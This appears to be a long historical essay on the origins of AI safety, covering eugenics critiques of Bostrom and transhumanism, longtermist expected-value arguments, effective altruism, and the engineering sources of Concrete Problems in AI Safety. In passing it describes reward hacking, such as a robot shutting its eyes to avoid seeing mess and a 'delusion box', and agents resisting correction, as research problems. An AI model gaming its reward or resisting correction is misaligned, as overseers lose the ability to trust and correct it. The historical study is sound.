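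Some transhumanist arguments also closely resemble those of earlier eugenicists. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer defended artificial insemination with selected sperm by suggesting that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child who embodied their ideals. In 2003 Bostrom speculated that some parents would find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. Bostrom may never have read Brewer, but both were answering the same worry about similar proposals.

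The critics are right that voluntary methods alone do not separate transhumanism from eugenics, because some eugenicists recommended them too. But a definition of eugenics broad enough to include all voluntary improvement also includes much of modern medicine. American doctors were making at least 20,000 prenatal diagnoses of genetic disorders a year in the late 1970s. Many pioneers of human genetics were active eugenicists, and the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer called genetic engineering a "new eugenics" in the 1960s. Dunér therefore prefers to speak of a "eugenic impulse", the historian Nathaniel Comfort's phrase for the wish both to relieve suffering and to perfect people. She thinks that singling out transhumanists as heirs to eugenics risks missing how many other people share this impulse.

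Transhumanists take this impulse further than most doctors would. They want to surpass the healthy human condition, not only restore it, and this ambition is what they most clearly share with Huxley. The ambition does not entail coercion or the ranking of races.

### Intelligence tests and the definition of AGI

The fourth step, from transhumanism to AGI, owes little to Huxley. He thought of advanced intelligence as a human achievement, and Dunér finds that, unlike later transhumanists, he never imagined a future without organic life. She names the novelist Arthur C. Clarke as a source for that idea. Clarke wrote in 1962 that "the tool we have invented is our successor". Good and Moravec also described machines that would surpass people, and they did not need Huxley's ideas to do so.

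Critics point instead to the way AI researchers define intelligence. In 1994 the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published a statement in the *Wall Street Journal*, signed by 52 researchers including herself, defending the science behind *The Bell Curve*, a controversial book on intelligence and social class. The statement defined intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. It also claimed that IQ tests were not biased against Black Americans, whose average score it put about 15 points below that of white Americans, and that genes might contribute to the gap. Gottfredson was linked to organised eugenics through her research funding, some of which came from the Pioneer Fund, founded in 1937 to promote eugenics.

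Shane Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, included this definition in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which gathered about seventy from psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers. They concluded that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

- *U*(*a*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*e*)) × *V*(*a*, *e*), added up over every environment *e* that a computer could simulate.

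*V*(*a*, *e*) is the total reward that agent *a* is expected to collect in environment *e*. *K*(*e*) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. An agent that learns to do well in almost any environment gets a high score.

The formula doesn't refer to human populations, IQ scores or heredity. Its weighting comes from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and its rewards come from reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter would almost certainly have reached the same result without Gottfredson's definition. The formula does put every agent on a single scale, as Charles Spearman did for people in 1904 when he proposed that one general factor lay behind their different mental abilities. Critics can fairly ask whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale, but that objection doesn't depend on Spearman's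 contact with eugenicists.

Microsoft's case was more embarrassing but no stronger as evidence of a link to eugenics. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, took its definition of intelligence from the 1994 statement and argued that the language model GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI. After critics pointed out the statement's other claims, the researchers revised the passage and used an informal definition based on reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Their experiments, which included asking GPT-4 to write programs and draw a unicorn, did not depend on the citation. The episode shows that the researchers either had not looked closely at their source or had not thought its other claims mattered, but it does not show that they agreed with those claims.

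Defenders of AI research also point to statistics. Galton developed correlation and regression while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of the rest of the subject, both campaigned for eugenics. Researchers in many fields, including those who measure racial bias, use their methods. If having eugenicist founders discredited a subject, critics would have to give up some of their best tools.

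The critics answer that transhumanism inherited an aim, the creation of superior beings, while statistics inherited only methods, such as the correlation coefficient. They can add that statisticians have faced their history more openly. In 2020 University College London took Galton's and Pearson's names off its buildings and lecture theatres, while More's magazine had dropped Huxley's name without explanation. The distinction between aims and methods is sound and weakens the comparison between transhumanism and statistics. But it also helps to defend Legg and Hutter's formula, which is a method and doesn't imply that anybody should build the agents it measures.

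### Bostrom's "dysgenic pressures" and his email

Evidence about Bostrom concerns AI safety more directly, because he did so much to found the field. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* listed "dysgenic pressures" among the ways humanity could permanently fail to reach its potential. Bostrom wrote that advanced societies might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seemed to have fewer children. This was an old eugenic fear, and Huxley had used the word "dysgenic" to express it forty years earlier.

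Bostrom then gave reasons not to worry. IQ scores had risen sharply during the twentieth century, and genetic engineering might soon let parents choose genes linked to intelligence. He also argued that human evolution was so slow that other developments would make the question irrelevant long before the pressures had much effect. Gault and Pearson (2023), in *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, reported that he had listed the pressures as an existential threat. That is true, but it suggests more concern than his paper does. Still, he took the fear from eugenics seriously enough to include it, and he proposed genetic selection as part of the answer.

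Bostrom wrote the email in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London. In a discussion of blunt language on the Extropians' list, he wrote that Black people were more stupid than white people, giving this as an example of a statement that he thought was true but that would offend people. He also used a racial slur. Torres came across the message in 2022 and described the discovery in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published by Truthdig on 23 January 2023.

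Bostrom had posted an apology earlier that month, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archives. He repudiated the email as disgusting, said it did not represent his views then or now, and said he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it. He said that whether genes contributed to group differences in cognitive ability was outside his expertise, and left the question to others. He also said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understood the term. Critics thought the apology expressed more regret for the slur than for the claim. Their complaint has some force, because he had originally said he believed the claim and could have answered them by saying he now thought it false.

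The University of Oxford said in January 2023 that it was investigating, and condemned the views in the email in the strongest terms. That August, Bostrom added a note to his apology saying the investigation had ended. He quoted the university as telling him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. His account is the only public source for the outcome, though the university is not known to have disputed it. The Centre for Effective Altruism also condemned his words as inconsistent with its belief that all people count equally.

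The email is direct evidence that one of the field's founders expressed a racist belief on the mailing list where he was developing his ideas, and expected some readers to tolerate it. It supports Torres's argument about attitudes better than any account of intellectual lineage could. It is weak evidence about the founder's argument for worrying about AI, which does not rely on race. When he told Yudkowsky in 1998 that designers should give machines human-friendly values, his reasons did not depend on whether groups of people differ in average IQ.

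Good's 1962 essay combines similar ideas, with "specially bred men and women" as the fallback if machines reached a ceiling. In both his essay and Bostrom's paper, breeding and superintelligence are separate possible futures, and the arrival of very intelligent machines would make breeding irrelevant. A eugenic idea near the control problem is therefore not surprising in itself, and it occurs in the scientific lineage as well as the transhumanist one.

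### Could the ancestry explain what AI safety leaves out?

The educational group Globaïa says in its guide to Gebru and Torres's paper that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. Silva and Oduro apply the charge to AI safety as a field, arguing that it neglects racism because of its eugenic ancestry. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as though he stood for all humanity.

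They looked for this neglect in papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, using a language model to classify each title and abstract. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. In another comparison, which did not depend on how they had classified the papers, only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. The model probably missed a few papers that named Black communities, and a paper may discuss race without mentioning it in the abstract, but such errors are unlikely to change the overall result.

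The reason for the result is much less clear. Silva and Oduro take the claim of eugenic ancestry from Gebru and Torres and do not test it. To find out whether that ancestry causes the neglect, they would need to compare safety with a technical field that has no such ancestry. They looked for mentions of race only in safety and ethics papers, so they cannot say whether image recognition or robotics researchers mention it more often. Their definitions also require the model to classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this, and it is one reason they measured vocabulary separately.

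Their other results fit poorly with an inherited ideology. Interpretability (explaining how a model works inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training together make up 72 per cent of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, dealt mainly with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. If a vision of apocalypse and utopia decided what researchers study, one would expect more papers on these subjects. Researchers may instead study what they can measure with a computer, as almost 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics.

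Some prominent people have also given their own reason for putting racism second. Silva and Oduro quote Hinton, who said that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Anyone who thought extinction likely could rank the dangers this way even if they had never heard of Huxley. Hinton may still be wrong, and people who suffer discrimination now have good grounds to object to his ranking.

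Many AI safety researchers would reply that none of this concerns the control problem, because Galton's opinions do not affect whether people can keep control of a very capable machine. Critics answer that the field's ancestry can still affect whom its researchers mean by "humanity" and which failures they count. The critics have at least one good example. Silva and Oduro cite papers that found that methods for making language models less toxic, and later alignment training, harmed speakers of African American English. These methods belong to safety work, but the researchers who found the harm published their findings as ethics.

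Those cases need no eugenic explanation, and neither does a well-known case of racial bias in medical software. In 2019 the physician Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a program used by American hospitals referred too few Black patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict costs, and hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Like the machine in Wiener's bottle factory, the program did what it was built to do, which was not what its designers wanted.

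## What did Oxford moral philosophy add?

Hinton's claim that extinction is a more serious threat than discrimination is a moral judgement as well as a forecast. Philosophers, several of them at Oxford, had been making such comparisons since the early 1970s, at first without any interest in AI.

Peter Singer, an Australian then teaching at Oxford, wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. He argued that if people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to. A person who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer thought the duty was the same if the child was ten thousand miles away, or if millions of other people could help and did nothing. He concluded that people had a duty to give to famine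 relief, and that it was wrong to spend the money on clothes just to look well dressed. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, the essay inspired Ord and MacAskill to set up the organisation, and 11,083 people have now taken its pledge.

Derek Parfit, of All Souls College, Oxford, extended the question to people who do not yet exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the death of 99 per cent. Parfit thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was much greater. Civilisation was only a few thousand years old, and the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years. A few survivors could rebuild, but if everyone died, nearly all of civilisation's possible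 history would be lost.

John Leslie, who taught in Canada, combined the science and ethics of human extinction in *The End of the World* (1996). He surveyed the ways humanity might die out and defended the view that this would be bad. Bill Joy took his estimate of the risk of extinction from Leslie's book.

### Bostrom and Ord

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom cited Leslie's book and thanked Leslie and Singer. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is both global and beyond recovery, unlike a genocide, which destroys its victims but is local, or damage to the ozone layer, which is global but which people can recover from. Bostrom wrote that from the perspective of humanity as a whole, even the world wars and AIDS were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He proposed "Maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximise the probability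 of avoiding existential disaster.

Besides extinction, Bostrom's category of existential risk includes a "crunch", in which people survive but can never develop into posthumans. Parfit's comparison did not depend on this idea, which reflects Bostrom's transhumanist past.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, should care more about preventing extinction than about developing technology quickly. Space contains enough matter and energy to support enormous numbers of people, and every year of delay in using it wastes some of these resources. But the resources will last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes less than a billionth of them, while extinction would waste them all. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one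 per cent of a billion. He thus argued for caution from the same hope of settling space that had made many Extropians impatient.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to general readers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Most of that risk came from AI whose goals conflict with human values, which he put at one in ten, compared with one in a thousand for nuclear war. These figures are Ord's own judgements, and nobody can check them. He also gave reasons for caution that do not depend on counting future people, such as a duty to earlier generations to preserve what they built.

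### Two ways to count the lives

Bostrom published the best-known calculation in 2013, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". It uses expected value, which multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability:

1. The Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, as Parfit supposed.
2. If it supports a billion people at a time and each lives for a century, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ future lives.
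3. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.
4. Reducing the risk by that amount is therefore worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

Bostrom considered this conservative, because it leaves out people who might live in space or as computer simulations.

Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe can have a large expected benefit even without counting future generations. About 8 billion people are alive today, so if a catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives. Gregory Lewis, who worked on biological risk at Bostrom's institute, published an argument of this kind in 2018 in *The Person-Affecting Value of Existential Risk Reduction*.

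| Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |

GiveWell has estimated that its best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. Saving 80 million people at that rate would cost $400 billion, so a programme that reduced the risk by a full percentage point for less would be a better use of money than those charities, even to someone with no interest in the distant future. To that person, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth only $400,000, but it would be worth $500 billion to somebody who accepts Bostrom's figure. Future people therefore matter most to the argument when the effect of the work is tiny. Neither calculation shows how much any actual research reduces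 the risk.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that writers have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. Bostrom's calculation counts 10¹⁶ future lives, which humanity would need to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries, to produce, so the risk in the calculation is the risk over that whole time. If the risk in every century is *r*, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For this to reach even one in a hundred million, the size of the reduction that Bostrom called "mere", *r* must be below about two in a million. Ord's estimate of the risk this century is about 90,000 times higher. Achieving Bostrom's reduction would therefore require people to make the world almost perfectly safe and keep it so.

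Thorstad has also considered reducing the risk in this century only. If the risk is one in six in every century, humanity can expect to survive for 5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + … = 5 more centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the total to 6. The gain would be one century at any constant level of risk. A century might contain ten billion lives, a million times fewer than 10¹⁶.

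Ord does not expect the risk to stay constant. He called his book *The Precipice* because he thinks humanity entered a dangerous period with the atomic bomb and could later reach lasting safety. If he is right, surviving this century would secure most of the future, and something like Bostrom's large number would apply again. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such a steep and permanent fall in risk. Some longtermists expect a well-controlled superintelligence to cause this fall, but then the argument for AI safety depends on optimism about what safe AI could do.

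Bostrom himself raised a different difficulty in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), which imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises a huge reward tomorrow in return for the victim's wallet. However unlikely the victim thinks this is, the mugger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Anyone who argues by multiplying 10⁻⁸ by 10¹⁶ has to explain why the victim should refuse.

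Torres objects to the values behind the numbers. In Torres's view, people who count possible lives by the trillion come to see the suffering of living people as unimportant, and Bostrom's remark about ripples shows this. Bostrom did call those disasters tragic for the people they affected, but his calculation also implies that a barely detectable reduction in risk is better than saving tens of millions of people alive now. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) returns to the question of what would make such an outcome bad. Torres has argued elsewhere that the harm of extinction lies in how it happens to the people who die, and that the absence of later generations is no further loss. This objection doesn't apply to the figure of 80 million, which counts only people who would be killed.

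Counting only living people does not always favour caution, though. Bostrom (2026) took this approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and found that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a superintelligence might greatly lengthen their lives, so a delay could mean that some people die before it can help them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out that in some of Bostrom's cases the best choice is to launch at once, even with a 95 per cent chance of doom. He found this focus on present people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he warned that he had set aside the perspective that gives priority to minimising existential risk.

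His results depend heavily on how much he expects superintelligence to lengthen and improve people's lives. Readers who expect smaller gains have less reason to hurry. The figure of 80 million is still a good reason to make AI safer, but it does not show whether people should wait for safer AI.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford also employed people to work on these questions. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the university more than £70 million. Bostrom secured a small part of it for a Future of Humanity Institute, initially for three years. One of his first recruits was Anders Sandberg, whom he knew from the Extropians. The two men lodged in Parfit's house, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history in the magazine *Asterisk*.

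Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute's first major project was a European study of the ethics of human enhancement. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in those years. Its members also discussed extinction, and Yudkowsky spoke at their 2008 conference on global catastrophes. AI became a main subject only in about 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

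Others had stated the control problem long before, and Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* four years before the institute opened. Bostrom's 2002 paper shows directly what he drew on. In a rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly die out, he put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might unknowingly be living in. He imagined a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. For further analysis he sent readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. He had presented an early version in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto.

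Sandberg writes that the institute "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", but he does not claim that it discovered the problem. One result was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom had said much the same to Yudkowsky in 1998. Another result was instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had published a version of it in 2008. In 2012, Bostrom set out both ideas in a philosophy journal, where academics could examine and cite them.

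So Oxford's philosophy institutions were founded after the control problem had been posed, and they gave people a reason to make it their top priority. Bostrom himself fits this order less neatly, because he was already a philosophy student in London when he argued with Yudkowsky on the list. Oxford also influenced the Rationalists, since the institute started Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew.

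The institute received much more money after *Superintelligence* was published. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff, along with interns and visiting researchers. Jan Leike, who spent time there, later helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies use to train chatbots on people's preferences. He went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI. The institute's programme on AI governance became a separate organisation outside the university in 2021.

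The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Former staff blamed university bureaucracy. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also thought the institute had suffered badly for being uncooperative, and another, Owen Cotton-Barratt, criticised Bostrom's management in his resignation letter. Ough found that the faculty wanted articles in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted ideas that might improve the world. An academic from another department told him that the philosophers had a low opinion of the institute.

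"Oxford moral philosophy" is a slightly misleading name for this part of the history. Most of the institute's staff were not philosophers, and outside donors paid for most of its work. Oxford provided rooms, colleagues and a famous name, which probably made politicians and computer scientists more willing to listen.

### How effective altruists came to AI

Giving What We Can began in 2009 with a focus on global poverty. Ord had studied how much good different health programmes do for the same money, and found that a donor who chose carelessly could lose 99 per cent of the possible benefit. Ranking causes this way can lead people away from the cause they started with. If preventing extinction is worth anything like 10¹⁶ lives, a small chance of preventing it ranks above the best malaria charity. Ord also worked at Bostrom's institute, so he was in regular contact with people who made that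 argument.

When effective altruists adopted AI as a cause depends on whom one counts as an effective altruist. Anthis (2022), in *Some early history of effective altruism*, describes the movement as the merger of four communities between 2008 and 2012: the Singularity Institute and LessWrong; GiveWell and the donors around it; the utilitarian forum Felicifia; and the Oxford charities. On this account, some of the movement's founders were worried about AI before the movement had a name. The communities were mixing early. In December 2010, according to *When Did EA Start?*, LessWrong held a contest for the best explanation of the movement's ideas, which Scott Alexander won with an essay on efficient charity. A year later, according to *Timeline of effective altruism*, members voted for "Centre for Effective Altruism" as the name of the umbrella body for Giving What We Can and the Oxford careers-advice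 group 80,000 Hours.

AI was still a minority interest among effective altruists in 2014. The first survey of the movement reached 813 people who considered themselves members, and global poverty was their most popular cause. *History of effective altruism* lists their top three charities, which fought malaria, treated parasitic worms and gave cash to poor families. Yudkowsky's institute came fourth. That was a high rank for a small group studying machines that did not exist, and it supports Anthis's view that the worry about AI was present early. Interest in AI grew over the next few years, as *Superintelligence* found readers and Open Philanthropy made AI one of its main areas for grants.

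Participants disagree about why effective altruism shifted towards longtermism. One commenter on *How old is the effective altruism movement?* suggested that critics think longtermist values were present all along but dormant while the movement was weak. The commenter's own view was that the movement was open to any cause at first, and that longtermist causes gradually won the debate as people found practical ways to help future generations, though the commenter admitted that this might describe only one person's path. Both accounts could be partly true, because the Singularity Institute's supporters were in the movement from the start, while people such as Karnofsky, who had criticised the institute in 2012, changed their minds later.

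Outside philosophers offer other explanations. In La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía*, Brian Berkey of the University of Pennsylvania says MacAskill and others turned to the future of humanity as worries about AI grew. If so, longtermism and the fear of AI helped to spread each other. Theodore Lechterman of IE University in Madrid thinks it is easier for a movement based on data to persuade engineers and entrepreneurs, who are used to making decisions with data. They were also more likely than most donors to know about AI.

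Thorstad puts more weight on money. He told New Humanist in 2024 that donors had deliberately built research centres at universities including Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and that philosophy was easy to influence because few others were funding it. In his account, the movement began with the conventional idea of doing good effectively, and then the longtermists "gained a lot of power and control". The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that longtermism and effective altruism are separate philosophies, and that some effective altruists reject longtermism. The ideas are separate, but the same donors paid for both, and Ord and MacAskill each wrote a book defending longtermism.

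Donors could influence members' work more easily than their beliefs. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* tells people choosing a career that "our first priority should be to survive", and the 80,000 Hours newsletter lists jobs for them working on threats to humanity.

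## Is safety engineering a separate root of technical AI safety?

Much of the technical work in AI safety resembles what engineers and statisticians were doing before Bostrom or Yudkowsky wrote about AI. The field may partly descend from that earlier work, or people who build machines may just run into similar problems.

### What the older disciplines had worked out

Nancy Leveson, who wrote *Safeware*, investigated the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Earlier models had hardware locks that physically blocked a dangerous beam. The makers of the Therac-25 left out the locks and relied on software, which had a fault that appeared only when an operator corrected a mistyped entry very quickly. Leveson concluded that safety belongs to a whole system, including the operators, the hospital's procedures and the company that handles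 complaints. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified. Engineers in her discipline, system safety, therefore start from the hazards, work out which limits must hold to prevent them, and determine who or what enforces each limit.

Software verification has a narrower aim. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation, now usually written {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if condition *P* holds before program *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* holds afterwards. A proof covers every input that satisfies *P*, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. But the proof is useful only if *Q* correctly describes what the program should do. People have to write *Q* themselves, and nobody knows how to formally state a condition such as "this picture contains a pedestrian".

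In a 2015 survey, Javier García and Fernando Fernández reviewed safe reinforcement learning, where a system has to avoid disasters as well as earn rewards. They sorted the methods into two families. The first changes what the system tries to maximise. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points on its usual route. A shortcut earns 20 points 99 times in 100, but the other time the robot hits somebody and loses 500 points. The shortcut averages 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 500 = 14.8 points, so an ordinary learner takes it. A learner that compares routes by their worst outcomes stays on the usual one. The second family changes how the system explores, for example by letting it learn from a human teacher's demonstrations before it tries anything itself.

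Statisticians had long studied what happens when a model meets data unlike the data it learned from. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀(*x*) is how common the input *x* was in training and *p*\*(*x*) is how common it is in use. If one patient in ten was over 70 in the training data and four in ten are over 70 in the hospital using the model, each older patient's record should count 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 times. This works only if age has the same relation to disease in both groups of patients. Hostile inputs are harder to handle, because an adversary chooses them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify it.

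Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, brought some of this together in "Engineering Safety in Machine Learning", which he released in January 2016. He defined safety as reducing both the risk of harm and people's uncertainty about that risk, and matched four engineering strategies to machine learning:

- **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard, as when airship builders stopped using hydrogen. In machine learning it could mean using a model that people can read and leaving out inputs that have no causal connection to the outcome.
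- **Safety reserves** are margins, like the extra load a bridge can carry. A model can have them if it still performs acceptably when the data differ from what its designers assumed.
- **Safe fail** means that a system does no harm when it breaks. A classifier can decline to answer and pass a difficult case to a person.
- **Procedural safeguards** are measures such as training and warnings. Varshney's equivalents included careful design of what users see, and publishing code and data.

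### The five problems and their references

Five months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) brought these disciplines together with the control problem. The paper set out five research problems about accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer had a task in mind and the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". It illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

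| Problem | What the robot might do | Sources in machine learning, statistics and engineering | Sources in writing on the control problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it is in the way | Control engineering; information theory | Stuart Armstrong's "low impact agents"; Russell's Berkeley group |
| Reward hacking | Shut its eyes so that it sees no mess | Advertising systems that amplify their own choices; Goodhart's law from economics | Theoretical papers on "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward |
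| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it cannot ask about every object | Learning from few labels; hierarchical reinforcement learning | An informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's own authors |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | García and Fernández's survey; robotics | None |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office | Shimodaira's weighting; econometrics | None |

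By a generous count, about 25 of the paper's 170 references come from writing on the control problem, including work by Russell's group, Christiano's blog and the 2015 open letter on beneficial AI. About half of these appear only in the introduction or in a closing list of related efforts. The other dozen all appear under side effects and reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues say these two problems had less previous research, while safe exploration was "arguably the most studied".

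The references therefore support different answers for different parts of the agenda. On safe exploration and distributional shift, *Concrete Problems* explicitly draws on older research, and it would probably have included the same problems if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence. The other parts look more like earlier ideas about superintelligence, restated as machine learning problems. Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, had asked on LessWrong in 2012 how to describe mathematically an AI that has little impact on the world. *Concrete Problems* turned this question into a problem a student could test with a simulated robot and some vases.

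The translation took technical work. The obvious way to discourage side effects is to penalise any difference between the present state of the world and its initial state, but this would also lead a robot to stop other people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the world instead with what it would have been if the robot had stood still. They noted that this can also fail, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 rule against disturbing things had avoided the first problem by assuming that only the agent changes the world. The 2016 paper mentions their article only in its list of related efforts.

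The discussion of reward hacking drew about equally on both traditions. In one example, researchers used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would keep time, and got a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Other examples were theoretical, such as a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter what it perceives and so believe that it is succeeding. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described the box at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, part of a series that Goertzel helped found.

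Verification had less influence on the paper. Some of the paper's authors liked to think of a machine-learning model as software with a contract. The implicit contract of most models was that they worked only if the world matched the training data, a condition that is rarely met and hard to check. The paper also praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but said that such proofs were often infeasible for modern machine learning.

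*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* leaves out system safety and cites neither Leveson nor Varshney. It supports its remark that accidents occur in almost any engineering discipline with a blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, one of its authors. Its closest link to Leveson is indirect, through a citation of Weld and Etzioni, who cited her.

### Its authors and their friends

Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning laboratory. Steinhardt was at Stanford, Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. All six did machine-learning research, which made it harder for colleagues to dismiss the subject. Olah (2016) wrote on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

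But several of them also knew the people behind that discussion. A grant from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's work on the paper. The authors thanked Legg for detailed feedback and Ord, Karnofsky, Daniel Dewey and Jessica Taylor for conversations. Dewey had worked at Bostrom's institute, and Taylor worked at Yudkowsky's. The paper calls these circles the "Futurist Community" and distinguishes its practical focus from theirs, but it cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky on long-term risk.

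Practical examples helped with an audience that disliked talk of superintelligence. In August 2016, Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, introduced an interview with Amodei for the Future of Life Institute by recalling how often researchers at four White House symposia on AI had insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei and colleagues had offered something both to such researchers and to people concerned about more advanced AI. They argued that people could discuss accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios, and that the problems would matter more as AI became more capable.

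### Two attempts to measure the field

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Balint Gyevnar of Edinburgh and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon tried to establish what AI safety research consists of. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and found 2,666 papers that combined words for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 117 more by following references from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. After reading abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383 papers that had a stated safety motive and lessons beyond a single application.

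They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", covered agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practice, and that treating existential risk as its defining concern drives away researchers who could contribute.

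The review is good evidence that many people work on reliability without thinking about extinction, but weaker evidence that their work grew out of safety engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh show that topics in AI safety resemble topics in aviation, nuclear power and control engineering, but they do not trace whether AI researchers learned from those fields. Their method also favours finding reliability work, because searching for "robust" returns a great deal of ordinary statistics and they left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the argument about the control problem took place. They acknowledge that omission and note that their search stopped on 1 November 2023.

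Roytburg and Miller studied how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They selected 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a language model. Of the selected papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

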